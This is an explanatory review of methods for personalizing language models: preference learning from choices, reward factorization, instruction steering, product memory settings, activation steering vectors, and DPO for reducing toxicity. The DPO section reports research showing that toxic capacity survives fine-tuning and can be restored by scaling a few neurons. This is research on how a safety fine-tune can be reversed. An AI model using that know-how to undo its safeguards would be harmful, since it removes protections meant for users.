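A fixed step size also ignores how much people usually differ. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that the weight on length has a standard deviation of 0.30 across users, and the weight on tables 0.78. A Bayesian method starts from these figures when estimating a new user's weights. In this example, its best estimates after the same choice would be 0.30 for length and 0.48 for tables. It now attributes most of the choice to the table, because users differ more in their taste for tables than in their taste for brevity.

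### Shared reward functions for new users

In this scheme, somebody has to list the features in advance. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) learns them from data. A neural network reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs J scores, φ₁(x, y) to φ_J(x, y), which are the same for all users. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of those scores, and each user's weights are a point in J-dimensional space.

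The training data form a grid with one row per user and one column per pair of responses, and each filled cell records which response that user preferred. Training adjusts the user weights and shared scores together to best predict the grid. This is awkward because many solutions make identical predictions. For example, doubling every score and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues begin with a standard matrix decomposition of the grid and penalize large user weights. When they left out either step, their results varied more between training runs.

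For a new user, the scores are already fixed and only the J weights need estimating. This is an ordinary logistic regression with a single best solution, and because J is small, it needs few answers from the user. On the PRISM data, using more than six shared scores helped little.

The method also uses each answer to choose the next question. It finds the combination of weights with the most uncertain estimate, then generates two responses that differ mainly in that combination. With 15 questions chosen this way, it predicted preferences as well as it did with more than 40 random ones.

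Most of the tests used simulated users. A language model played 84 of them, each with two assigned traits such as a liking for concise responses. After 5, 10 and 20 answers from a new user, the method scored 77%, 83% and 85%. Variational Preference Learning, an earlier method that summarizes each user with a neural network, scored 78%, 80% and 80%. The advantage is therefore in making use of additional answers. (The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures are win rates or a measure of how well each method predicts choices.)

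Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the method on 28 volunteers, using the scores learned from simulated users. Each volunteer compared 30 pairs of responses. The researchers used the first 15 to estimate the volunteer's weights. Each of the other 15 paired GPT-4o's default response with one adapted to the volunteer, who did not know that the purpose had changed. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 57.4% to 76.6%.

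This is good evidence that people preferred the adapted responses, but weaker evidence that they did so because the responses suited their individual tastes. The comparison was with a default response, and some of the changes may have pleased almost anybody. Comparing each volunteer's version with one adapted to a different volunteer would have helped show whether the individual tailoring mattered.

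Another test compared learned profiles with instructions that PRISM's participants had written for an AI model. Responses that followed the instructions beat unpersonalized ones 61.9% of the time, while responses based on reward factorization did so 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. PRISM had asked for principles that any AI should follow, which mostly produced general virtues such as factuality and professionalism, so the result doesn't show that instructions are a poor way to steer. Language models also judged the responses, and they supplied many of the preferences because the participants had rated different prompts.

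Even with a good method, many different weightings will fit a user's first five answers about equally well. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes existing methods for representing each user by a single point without recording how uncertain that point is. Shenfeld and colleagues do calculate uncertainty, but they use it to choose the next question.

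### Turning tastes into instructions

Fradkin and colleagues, at Boston University, tested whether a few plain instructions can convey a learned profile to a model. Their data come from Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, see responses from two anonymous models, and then choose one, declare a tie or reject both. The team used 115,396 English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025 to estimate preferences, and another 12,921 to test the predictions.

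They described each response by 13 features, including length, lists, emoji, links, tone and hedging. A language model also scored each response's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. A second model agreed with the first 81% of the time on whether a response's accuracy was low, medium or high.

Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, mainly because people rejected bad answers. All else equal, an average user chooses a response with an accuracy of 7 over one with a 3 73% of the time, but chooses a perfect response over a 7 only 57% of the time. Tastes in style vary so much that the average can be misleading. The average user chooses a response with a table over an otherwise identical one 54% of the time, yet 42% of users prefer the version without the table, and 46% dislike emoji.

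Arena's public data rarely link one person's votes over time, so the team could not estimate any real individual's tastes. Instead, they estimated how tastes vary across the population and drew simulated users from that distribution. For each of 100 simulated users, they wrote up to four instructions, one for each style preference that differed from the average by more than 0.35 logits. One user's list asked for a short answer, no links, measured claims and no emoji. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered each of 100 prompts once without instructions and once with each user's instructions.

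Judged by the intended user's estimated tastes, the steered response beat a new unsteered one 68% of the time. It won only 49% of the time when judged by the average user's tastes, and by the tastes of other simulated users it was on average very slightly worse than no steering. These results indicate that the gain came from matching instructions to a particular user, a comparison the study with 28 volunteers did not make. Instructions also helped the other five models the team steered, whose steered responses beat their own unsteered ones 67% to 71% of the time.

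The alternative to instructing one model is to collect several models' responses and pick the one that best suits the user. The table compares the two approaches for the same users and prompts. Each win rate is against Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary response.

| Source of the response | Responses generated | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten models' responses for the average user | 10 | 52% |
| Best of ten models' responses for this user | 10 | 65% |
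| Gemini 2.5 Pro with this user's instructions | 1 | 68% |
| Model chosen in advance for this user, with instructions | 1 | 72% |
| Best of six models' responses for this user, with and without instructions | 12 | 77% |

Choosing among ten models hardly helps without knowledge of the user. If the user's preferences are known, stating them in the prompt works about as well as choosing and requires only one response. Part of the benefit of choosing comes from having many attempts. On a larger set of prompts, picking the best of ten Gemini responses for each user won 61% of the time, compared with 65% for picking the best response from ten different models.

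All of these figures are for cases where the user's tastes are already known. To see how quickly a system could learn them, Fradkin and colleagues simulated 200 new users. In each round, the user compared a response from the model that currently seemed best for them with one from another model picked at random, and the system updated its estimate of their tastes using Bayes' rule. The team then measured how well the system chose among the ten models' responses to new prompts. Ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap between choosing for the average user and choosing with full knowledge of the user's tastes, and forty closed 58%.

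Instructions based on learned tastes improved at a similar rate. They gained 0.37 logits after 10 comparisons and 0.71 after 40, which is 63% of the gain with known tastes. After 40 comparisons, the learned lists averaged 2.0 instructions, compared with 3.0 for known tastes. A Bayesian estimate stays close to the average until there is evidence of a difference, so the list includes a taste only once the user's choices support it.

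These results are seriously limited because nobody voted on the steered responses. The same estimated preferences determined both the instructions and the scores. If the estimate exaggerates how much people care about emoji, the instructions will target emoji, and responses that follow them will get inflated scores. Entesari and colleagues' experiment with activation steering has the same weakness.

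Links account for 42% of the gain from steering Gemini, although only 4% of the responses in the Arena data contain one. The estimated preferences give a link the same value whether or not it works, and a model told to include links may invent some. If links were worth nothing, steering would still help, winning 61% of the time, but it would lose its small lead over choosing among ten models, which would win 64%.

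The simulations also assume that each user's tastes stay the same. Because the data rarely track a voter from one day to the next, the estimate cannot distinguish two people with opposite tastes from one person who wants tables for some tasks and not for others. If much of the variation comes from individuals wanting different things for different tasks, 40 comparisons will reveal less about a user's next choice than the simulation suggests. Fradkin and colleagues say that repeated choices by the same people over a longer period would settle this. They add that Arena's users chose to take part and may have unusual tastes, and that newer models are much better than those in their sample. The method is therefore likely to remain useful for longer than the exact percentages.

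### Settings in ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT lets users choose a default style or one of six personalities: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. The choice affects conversation but generally not the emails, code or other documents a user asks for. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a separate menu that gives users crude control over steering strength, offering "More", "Default" or "Less" for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* dates this menu to December 2025. OpenAI intends responses to stay just as long and complete when users choose less warmth or enthusiasm.

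Users can add custom instructions in their own words. Custom instructions, saved memories and the chosen personality can conflict. OpenAI warns that a saved memory, such as a preference for serious responses, may weaken or override the personality.

Claude relies more on written instructions. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes account-wide instructions, project instructions, and styles. Anthropic introduced custom styles in *Tailor Claude’s responses to your personal style*, and users could then choose presets such as Formal and Concise or have Claude derive a style from samples of their writing. According to Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills*, users now apply such a style by typing a command, or describe the same behavior in their account-wide instructions.

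Both products also learn from past conversations. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT originally used a list of saved memories and, since April 2025, has also drawn on all of a user's past conversations. Depending on the plan and region, it can now also use files and connected apps such as Gmail. Glennon reports in *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It* that Claude's memory has been available to all users since March 2026. Claude keeps a running summary of details such as the user's job and preferred formatting, and the user can view this summary.

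Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and a list of sources may appear below a personalized response. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the summary may omit details and that the sources may not show everything that shaped a response. Users who want a response without personalization can open a temporary chat and select "Unpersonalized" before the chat starts.

A model can also remember a preference without acting on it. Among other things, OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT follows preferences a user mentioned earlier, such as being vegetarian. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own scores as 55.3% for the 2025 memory system and 71.3% for the 2026 one.

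## Adapting responses to a user through the model's activations

To steer a model with a prompt, someone has to put the user's preference into words, and the model may still not follow it. A steering vector needs no written description or extra prompt text, and each user's vector takes up little storage, which makes the method attractive for a service with many users. It is much less certain that a vector can capture the preferences of a real user, who usually wants several things at once.

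### Making a steering vector

The first step is to collect two sets of responses, one that shows an attribute and one that lacks it. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write instructions to use a style, instructions to avoid it, and everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model they planned to steer then answered the questions under both kinds of instruction. GPT-4.1-mini scored each answer for the style from 0 to 100, and the team kept only answers on the intended side of 50.

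The two sets should cover the same subjects, because an activation reflects everything about a text, including its topic. If both sets discuss coffee and exercise equally often, those topics contribute about equally to both averages and mostly cancel when one average is subtracted from the other.

Next, the developer records the activations at one layer for every token of every response and averages them within each set. If m₊ is the average for responses with the attribute and m₋ the average for those without it, the steering vector is

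v = m₊ − m₋.

When the model writes a new response, the developer replaces the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv,

where α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes toward the opposite of the attribute. The method assumes that the model represents the attribute, at least roughly, as a direction among its activations. *FleetPilot* (2026) calls this the linear representation hypothesis and notes that the result also depends on the later layers, whose computations are not linear. Doubling α therefore need not double the effect.

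The layer and strength have to be found by trial. Subbiah and colleagues tried layers 16 and 20 with whole-number strengths from 1 to 5, and had the model answer five questions at each setting. They kept the setting with the strongest style among those whose answers averaged at least 75 out of 100 for coherence, then tried finer steps around it. Xuan and colleagues, whose assistant offers help unprompted, favor layers where the two averages are furthest apart. That distance alone may be misleading. In both models that Subbiah and colleagues steered, the typical vector was about twice as long at layer 20 as at layer 16, perhaps only because activations are larger there.

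### An example with two numbers

Suppose a model's activations contained only two numbers instead of thousands. The first is higher when a response recommends expensive restaurants, and the second is higher when the response is long. Two responses that recommend luxury have activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), which average (3, 2). Two that recommend budget options have (1, 0) and (−1, 2), which average (0, 1). The steering vector for luxury is (3, 2) − (0, 1) = (3, 1).

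A new request for a restaurant produces the activation (1, 1). Suppose, for simplicity, that the later layers compute the log-odds of naming an expensive place by subtracting 2 from the first number.

| Strength α | Steered activation | Chance of an expensive recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 8% |
| 0 | (1, 1) | 27% |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | 62% |
| 1 | (4, 2) | 88% |

The second number also rises with the strength, so the responses get longer. This side effect arises because the luxury responses in the examples happened to be longer on average. If the two sets had matched in average length, the vector would have been (3, 0).

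The direction can also come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a weight for each number in the activation in order to tell the two sets apart. Those weights form a vector. In the example, the probe that leaves the widest gap between the two sets points along (1, 1), so steering with it would raise length as much as price. The direction that best separates two sets can differ from the direction between their averages. *The Steerable Self* compared methods on small Llama models and found that adding activations gave the most consistent control of the Big Five personality traits, raising a model judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer. Steering with probes was less reliable.

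A developer can also train the vector. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model's weights stay frozen and only the vector changes. Training adjusts the vector until adding it makes responses with the attribute more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely. This optimizes the vector directly for its effect on the model's output, but each attribute requires its own training run.

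### Letting the user set the strength

Because the strength is a single number, a chatbot can let the user set it, for example with a slider from budget to luxury. The chatbot could instead ask the user to complete a short calibration step, or estimate the strength from the conversation. Estimating it requires the least effort from the user but also gives them the least control. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on such interfaces suggesting that people value setting the strength directly.

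The range of a slider cannot be set from the raw value of α alone, because the same value can move two models by very different amounts. At layer 20, the average vector was about 29 units long in the Qwen model that Subbiah and colleagues steered and about 4 in their Llama model. The slider should end at the largest strength at which the text remains usable, which has to be measured for each vector. *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time* describes an automated search for strengths that bring out a personality trait while keeping perplexity within a limit.

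Like a settings menu, a slider is also limited to the attributes that somebody thought to include. To find a direction for a preference that nobody has named, a system has to learn from what the user does.

### Vectors from requests for revisions

Wang and colleagues' method, UPSHIFT, takes its contrasting responses from ordinary conversations. When a user asks a model to shorten an answer or show a derivation, the responses before and after the request form a natural pair. For each past conversation s, the method subtracts the average activation of the first response from that of a later one, then averages these differences over all S of the user's conversations:

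d_s = h_s(after) − h_s(before)

v = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_S) / S.

It then adds αv to the model's activations when the model answers the user's next question. Some earlier methods instead imitate the user's own writing, but someone who types short questions may still want long answers.

A single revision may only correct a fact or change the subject. Wang and colleagues assume that such changes vary between conversations, while the user's tastes recur. If these varying changes are independent, averaging over 60 conversations shrinks their combined effect by a factor of nearly eight (the square root of 60) without shrinking the effect of the user's tastes.

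They tested this with 40 simulated users, each based on a real person's public LinkedIn profile. A language model played each user in 60 conversations of four rounds. They did not give the profile to the assistant being steered, which was Qwen3-8B or the larger Qwen3-32B. The assistant then answered questions on ten new topics per user, with and without steering. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged which of two responses the person would prefer, given the profile but no information about how either response was produced.

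The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess, where the gap between two ratings implies a win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)) for the higher-rated side. Steering worked best when the method compared the first response in each conversation with the last and averaged over whole responses. On Qwen3-8B, this setting was rated 1605.2 and the unsteered model 1364.0, which implies that the steered model would win about 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues also compared each user's vector with other users' vectors and with its own reverse.

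| Comparison | Elo gap, Qwen3-8B | Implied win rate | Elo gap, Qwen3-32B | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting against no steering | 241 | 80% | 250 | 81% |
| User's own vector against other users' vectors | 32 to 72 | 55% to 60% | 37 to 105 | 55% to 65% |
| User's own vector against the same vector reversed | about 240 | 80% | about 282 | 84% |

Most of the improvement from steering seems to come from something the users' vectors have in common, although Wang and colleagues conclude from the last two comparisons that it comes from the user-specific direction. On Qwen3-8B, steering as a whole gained 241 points, while using the right person's vector instead of somebody else's gained at most 72. A shared effect is plausible because every vector points from a first attempt toward a response that the model wrote after feedback, and nearly anybody might prefer the second. The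 reversed vector would do badly for the same reason. The size of the personal part is uncertain because the comparison between users covered only five of the 40.

By contrast, the instructions that Fradkin and colleagues wrote for simulated users helped only the users they were written for. For UPSHIFT, subtracting the average of all users' vectors from each user's vector would remove the part they share and show how much the rest achieves.

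A language model also supplied every judgment of what these users wanted. The LinkedIn profiles list jobs and education but no preferences about responses, so both the simulated user and the judge had to infer those preferences from a career history. Their inferences may match each other better than they match the real person's preferences. The paper's introduction mentions controls for response length and tests of general capability, but its results include neither. A vector that only made responses longer or more thorough could explain much of the gain.

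A second test used PrefEval, a benchmark in which a user reveals a preference, a long stretch of unrelated conversation follows, and the model then has to answer a question in line with the preference. Steering raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 68.8% to 76.4% when it wrote a response, again according to a model judge, and from 78.4% to 83.6% when it only had to pick out the right preference. Both gains are for a steering strength of 0.05. They were smaller at 0.02 and slightly smaller at 0.07. The preference was still in the prompt, so the test shows that a vector can help a model act on what it has read, but not that the vector could replace the text.

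A company that uses UPSHIFT may have to recompute every user's vector when it updates the model, because a direction found in one version may not mean the same thing in the next.

### Which styles a vector can control

Subbiah and colleagues tested steering on a wider range of attributes than most studies. They made vectors for 36 style traits from PLUME, a benchmark in which a model writes emails and summaries for users with particular tastes, and used them to steer Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

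Steering worked better for some traits than others, even under the conditions used to tune the vectors. Each model's ten most controllable traits included bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions, capitals for emphasis, and formal or informal tone. The ten least controllable included rhyme, screenplay format, conditional sentences and the style of a tweet. Success with some traits depended on the model: emoji worked very well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama. When steering failed, Qwen more often became incoherent, while Llama more often failed to show the trait.

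The pattern makes sense because the method adds the same vector at every token, which suits an attribute that can appear anywhere in the text, such as formality. Rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines, and a constant vector gives the model no information about where a line ends. Some newer methods steer only selected tokens, but they need a rule for selecting them.

The vectors also transferred poorly to other tasks. Subbiah and colleagues tuned them on short questions, like those used to make them, then applied them to 100 emails and 125 summaries. Many traits became much weaker, especially in summaries, perhaps because a summary is normally impersonal and leaves little room for style. Headers and second-person narration transferred badly in both models. The vectors may partly encode how a style looks in the chatty answers they were made from, such as answers about coffee.

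Some of this drop may come from how the responses were scored. GPT-4.1-mini scored the short answers from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the emails and summaries from −2 to 2, and their standards may differ. The style of a tweet, for example, scored poorly on the short questions and much better on the writing tasks. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on the judge as well as the task. Using the same judge for both kinds of text would have shown whether the change of judge contributed to the drop. They also tested only fairly small models, so it is unclear whether larger ones have the same problems.

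### Combining several preferences

Most users have several preferences. A prompt can list them all, but steering vectors for different preferences change the same activations and can interfere with one another.

Overlap between the vectors is one cause of interference. In the restaurant example, suppose the user also wants longer explanations, and the vector for length is (−2, 1) because most of the long examples happened to recommend cheap places. Adding both vectors at full strength gives (3, 1) + (−2, 1) = (1, 2), which reduces the push toward expensive restaurants from 3 to 1. A standard remedy, orthogonalization, removes from the second vector the part that lies along the first. This changes (−2, 1) to (−0.5, 1.5) and the total to (2.5, 2.5), so the push toward expensive restaurants rises back to 2.5. Real traits also seem to overlap. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2026) reports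 that personality traits share a small set of directions in the models it studied.

The other cause is the total size of the change to the activations. Each vector may be safe at its own tuned strength, but two together can move the activations too far for the later layers to process correctly, making the text incoherent.

Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways of applying two vectors at once. Orthogonalization adds the adjusted vectors at their tuned strengths. The "different layers" method adds each vector at a separate layer. The tuned mean multiplies each vector by its tuned strength, then averages them. The unit-norm method rescales each vector to length 1, averages them, and multiplies the result by one shared strength. The table gives the change in trait score relative to using each vector alone, which scored about 76 for Qwen and 72 for Llama.

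| Method | Change in trait score, Qwen | Coherence, Qwen | Change in trait score, Llama | Coherence, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | −40.1 | 97.0 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

Every method lost between about 16 and 40 points of trait expression. Only the unit-norm methods kept coherence above 75, the team's minimum for single vectors. Orthogonalization did not prevent a large loss in either model, so overlap between the vectors is probably not the only cause. That evidence is limited because the team could orthogonalize two vectors only when both worked best at the same layer, and otherwise applied them at different layers.

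In the unit-norm method, each of n vectors contributes a push of length α/n. Subbiah and colleagues set α to twice the average length of the vectors at that layer, so with two vectors each trait gets a push of about one average vector length. A vector used alone could have a strength of up to about five times its own length. The unit-norm push is therefore fairly gentle, which protects coherence but can leave a trait too weak to notice.

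Adding more vectors weakens each push further. With four, each trait gets half an average length. If the vectors are at right angles, the total push has length α/√n, which falls from about 1.4 average lengths with two vectors to 1 with four. As the team added vectors with this method, coherence rose and the traits became weaker. Raising α would strengthen the traits again, but the developer would then have to tune it for each number of preferences.

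The unit-norm method also doesn't tune each trait separately, so a trait that needs strong steering gets no more than one that needs weak steering. At layer 20 in Qwen, one trait scored 63.0 and the other 49.7. Subbiah and colleagues consider this imbalance a particular weakness of the method, though the tuned mean produced a wider gap in Llama, 61.9 against 42.8.

Each PLUME user has four preferences. With all four at once, most methods either produced no measurable trait expression in the emails and summaries or scored below zero. The best method was unit norm at layer 20 for Qwen and the tuned mean for Llama.

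More encouragingly, *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders* reports that users can combine trait vectors into a new personality by adjusting their strengths, with no further training. Its evidence includes the model's answers to a personality questionnaire, which do not show that the traits would carry over to an email. Wicaksana and colleagues cite earlier research in which giving each vector its own layer worked better than merging the vectors, but Subbiah and colleagues found that separate layers badly damaged coherence. Wicaksana and colleagues' method chooses a layer for each vector at every token, and it gave the strongest control in 21 of 28 tests. Those tests used harmful traits, such as power-seeking, so it is unclear how well the method would work for personal tastes.

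### Learning five preferences from feedback

Xuan and colleagues' assistant applies five vectors at once for each user, covering when to interrupt, which tasks to prioritize, how much to do without asking, how to communicate, and how to adapt to the setting. When a user rejects or ignores a suggestion, or gives a low rating, the system updates the vector for each preference involved, using the rejected message as the negative example and the user's written comment as the positive one. It also strengthens that vector, up to a fixed limit, but the increase fades if no further feedback supports it.

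These pairs are less clean than pairs made of a response and its revision. A comment such as "ask me first" describes good behavior but is not an example of it, so the difference between the averages also reflects how a user's complaint differs from an assistant's message.

The team first fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on simulated conversations, then added steering. In simulated tests on unfamiliar activities, steering raised the share of correct decisions about when to interrupt by 10 percentage points over the fine-tuned model alone. The 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to 20 points, so the gain could be due to chance. Ratings of the interactions did not change. Quality did not visibly decline over 500 simulated interactions. This suggests that summing five vectors need not ruin a model's output if their strengths stay limited, but it may also be because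 the vectors had little effect.

In a test, 34 people preferred the complete system's responses to an unpersonalized assistant's in 62% of comparisons. But the system had apparently adapted its responses to simulated personas, not to the people judging them. The test also measured fine-tuning and steering together, so it provides little evidence about whether steering fits an individual.

A second study tested an assistant that adapted to the participants themselves. Each participant had ten interactions with an assistant that learned from feedback, one that did not, or one that alternated between the two. The group with the learning assistant gave higher average ratings for trust, comfort and satisfaction, and some participants noticed fewer interruptions or shorter messages after asking for them. Xuan and colleagues treat these ratings only as a description of what happened in the study,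 because the three groups had just 34 people in total.

### Vectors that change with the request

UPSHIFT combines all of a user's revisions into one vector instead of adding several, but averaging the revisions can weaken or cancel preferences. If a user asks for shorter answers about code in 30 conversations and longer answers about history in another 30, the two requests cancel. A preference that comes up in only 10 of 60 conversations contributes a sixth of its full strength. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that one vector cannot apply conflicting preferences to different tasks, and suggest using several directions or selecting one by context.

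*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) combines a global vector for a user's stable writing habits with local vectors for habits that vary with context, and retrieves the relevant ones for each request. *FleetPilot* computes a new direction for each request from the user's history. This should help when a user wants different things for different tasks, if the history contains enough similar requests.

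*FleetPilot* also keeps relevant passages from the user's history in the prompt. A vector can make every response a little warmer or shorter, but it is poorly suited to storing a specific fact, such as a user's peanut allergy. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) describes activations as a possible third place to keep information about a user, after the weights and the prompt. It notes that steering reliably shifts a model's general dispositions, whereas text in the prompt is exact but disappears when the session ends unless the system retrieves it. For most users, a sensible design would probably put facts and explicit requests in the prompt and use a vector only for broad style.

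## Training preferences and lower toxicity into the weights

Training changes the weights once, and each response afterwards takes no more computation than before, whereas a developer has to apply an instruction or a steering vector again for every response. Training is therefore most worthwhile when many requests share one target, such as less toxic text from a model that serves millions of people, or when the alternative is as slow as PPLM. But the developer fixes the steering strength during training, so a user cannot turn it down for a single request. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) sets the strength by varying the number of training steps while checking fluency.

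### Direct preference optimization

The older way to train on preferences is to build a reward model, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's average reward minus the KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method, DPO, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

DPO turns the formula for the target distribution q* around. Solving it for the reward gives

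r(x, y) = β log(q*(y | x) / p(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Any trained model q therefore implies a reward, which is higher for responses that have become more likely than they were under the original model p. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute in practice, cancels out. If y₊ is the preferred response and y₋ the rejected one, the predicted chance of that preference is

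σ(β log(q(y₊ | x) / p(y₊ | x)) − β log(q(y₋ | x) / p(y₋ | x))),

where σ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the weights of q to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible. The original model stays frozen, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that comparing against it builds in the KL penalty.

For reducing toxicity, each training example consists of a prompt, a less toxic continuation y₊ and a more toxic continuation y₋. Suppose the prompt is "You are such a piece of", and the original model gives "work" a probability of 0.10 and an insult 0.40. Before training, q equals p, so the predicted chance of preferring "work" is 50%. If training raises "work" to 0.15 and lowers the insult to 0.20, the ratios q/p are 1.5 and 0.5, and their logarithms differ by log 3. With β = 1, the predicted chance is now 75%. With β = 0.1, it is only 53%, and reaching 75%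 would require changing the odds between the two continuations by a factor of 3¹⁰, about 59,000. Training with a small β therefore moves the model much further from the original.

The calculation depends only on how the two ratios compare, so training can succeed on a pair even if both continuations become less likely, as long as the toxic one's probability falls further.

A toxicity classifier can rank the two continuations in each pair, so people don't have to label them. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) also ranks them with probes, which detect toxicity from a model's activations. It presents this as a proof of concept rather than a likely improvement on an ordinary classifier, since toxicity is easy to detect in the text itself.

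### DPO with an offset

A ranked pair shows which continuation is less toxic but not by how much. DPO treats a pair with toxicity scores of 0.90 and 0.89 the same way as a pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.02, although the difference in the first pair may be only classifier noise. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) subtract an offset from the difference inside σ. The offset grows with the gap between the two scores, so the model has to separate a pair more widely when the preference is stronger.

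In their toxicity experiment, the offset is the logarithm of the gap. If the scores run from 0 to 1, this logarithm is never positive, so the offset mainly lowers the margin required for pairs with small gaps. As in the rule for learning a taste profile, each pair changes the weights in proportion to 1 minus the predicted chance of the preference. At the start of training, that factor is 0.5 for every pair under plain DPO, but with the offset it is 0.47 for a gap of 0.9 and 0.05 for a gap of 0.05, so pairs with nearly equal scores have little influence.

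Amini and colleagues sampled continuations from GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model from 2021, using 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with toxicity scores above 0.3. They ranked the continuations with a hate-speech classifier and trained the model at six values of β from 0.05 to 0.5. With 8,000 or 9,000 training pairs, plain DPO barely reduced toxicity at any β, while the offset version nearly halved it. With 10,000 pairs, plain DPO came much closer to the offset version, which accounted for 57% of the best trade-offs between toxicity and KL divergence, compared with all of them for the smaller sets.

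The offset therefore seems most useful when data are scarce. It is odd, though, that 11% more data made plain DPO work when it had barely worked before. It may have been close to a threshold that also depends on other training settings. If so, the size of its disadvantage would not carry over to other models. The experiment also measured the downside only as KL divergence, not as a loss of quality.

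### What DPO changes inside a model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what happens to a model's ability to produce toxic text when DPO trains it not to. The small network in each layer adds up thousands of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the incoming activation. A vector together with its coefficient is called a neuron. They trained a probe to recognize toxic comments from the activations of a medium-sized GPT-2, then found the 128 vectors whose directions were closest to the probe's. The closest matches raised the probability of swearwords and insults.

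The 24,576 training pairs came from Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2's ordinary continuation was the preferred response, and PPLM, used here to steer toward toxicity, generated the rejected one. After DPO, the average Perspective toxicity score on 1,199 challenging prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

DPO hardly changed the weights, and the toxic vectors were still there. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activations, so prompts that used to give the toxic vectors large coefficients no longer did. To confirm this, Lee and colleagues took seven toxic vectors and multiplied the weights that determine their coefficients by ten. Toxicity returned to 0.458, and perplexity did not rise. DPO had taught the model to bypass its capacity for toxic text but had not removed it, so anyone with access to the weights could bring the toxicity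 back.

A later study co-authored by Lee corrects part of this account. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the toxic neurons of four models to their post-DPO values and left everything else unchanged. If those neurons explained the effect, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it does under DPO. The last column below shows how much of DPO's reduction this change achieved. The toxicity scores come from Detoxify, and the perplexities are converted from the paper's logarithms.

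| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after DPO | Perplexity before | Perplexity after DPO | Reduction from toxic neurons alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 7.0 | 14.7 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 100 | 172 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 5.8 | 7.5 | 17% |

The rest of the effect is spread across the model. After DPO, slightly more than half of all neurons contributed less to toxicity and the others contributed more, for a net reduction. When Yang and colleagues changed only the first group, toxicity fell somewhat more than under DPO in two models and slightly less in the other two.

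These results agree with the earlier finding that DPO leaves the toxic vectors themselves almost unchanged. But the evidence that scaling up seven neurons undoes DPO comes only from GPT-2, where toxic neurons matter most. The same scaling might not work on Llama or Gemma.

The perplexities suggest that the GPT-2 results also understated DPO's side effects. DPO raised GPT-2's perplexity by 7% but more than doubled Llama's. The training pairs, which followed Lee and colleagues' method, may be one reason. If GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuations for all four models, training pulled Llama toward the style of a much weaker model. Another measure, the overlap between generated text and real Wikipedia sentences, hardly changed.

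DPO's effect partly resembles that of a steering vector. For a choice between two possible next tokens, *MetaSteer* (2026) approximates DPO as adding one fixed direction to the model's final activation. Yang and colleagues' measurements partly support this. Subtracting the toxicity probe's direction from the final layer achieved 50% to 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

### Rewriting toxic training data

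If DPO only bypasses what a model learned from toxic text, that is a reason to deal with the text before training. Removing it with strict filters weakened the model that Welbl and colleagues trained. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrite toxic passages instead, so that their other content stays in the training data.

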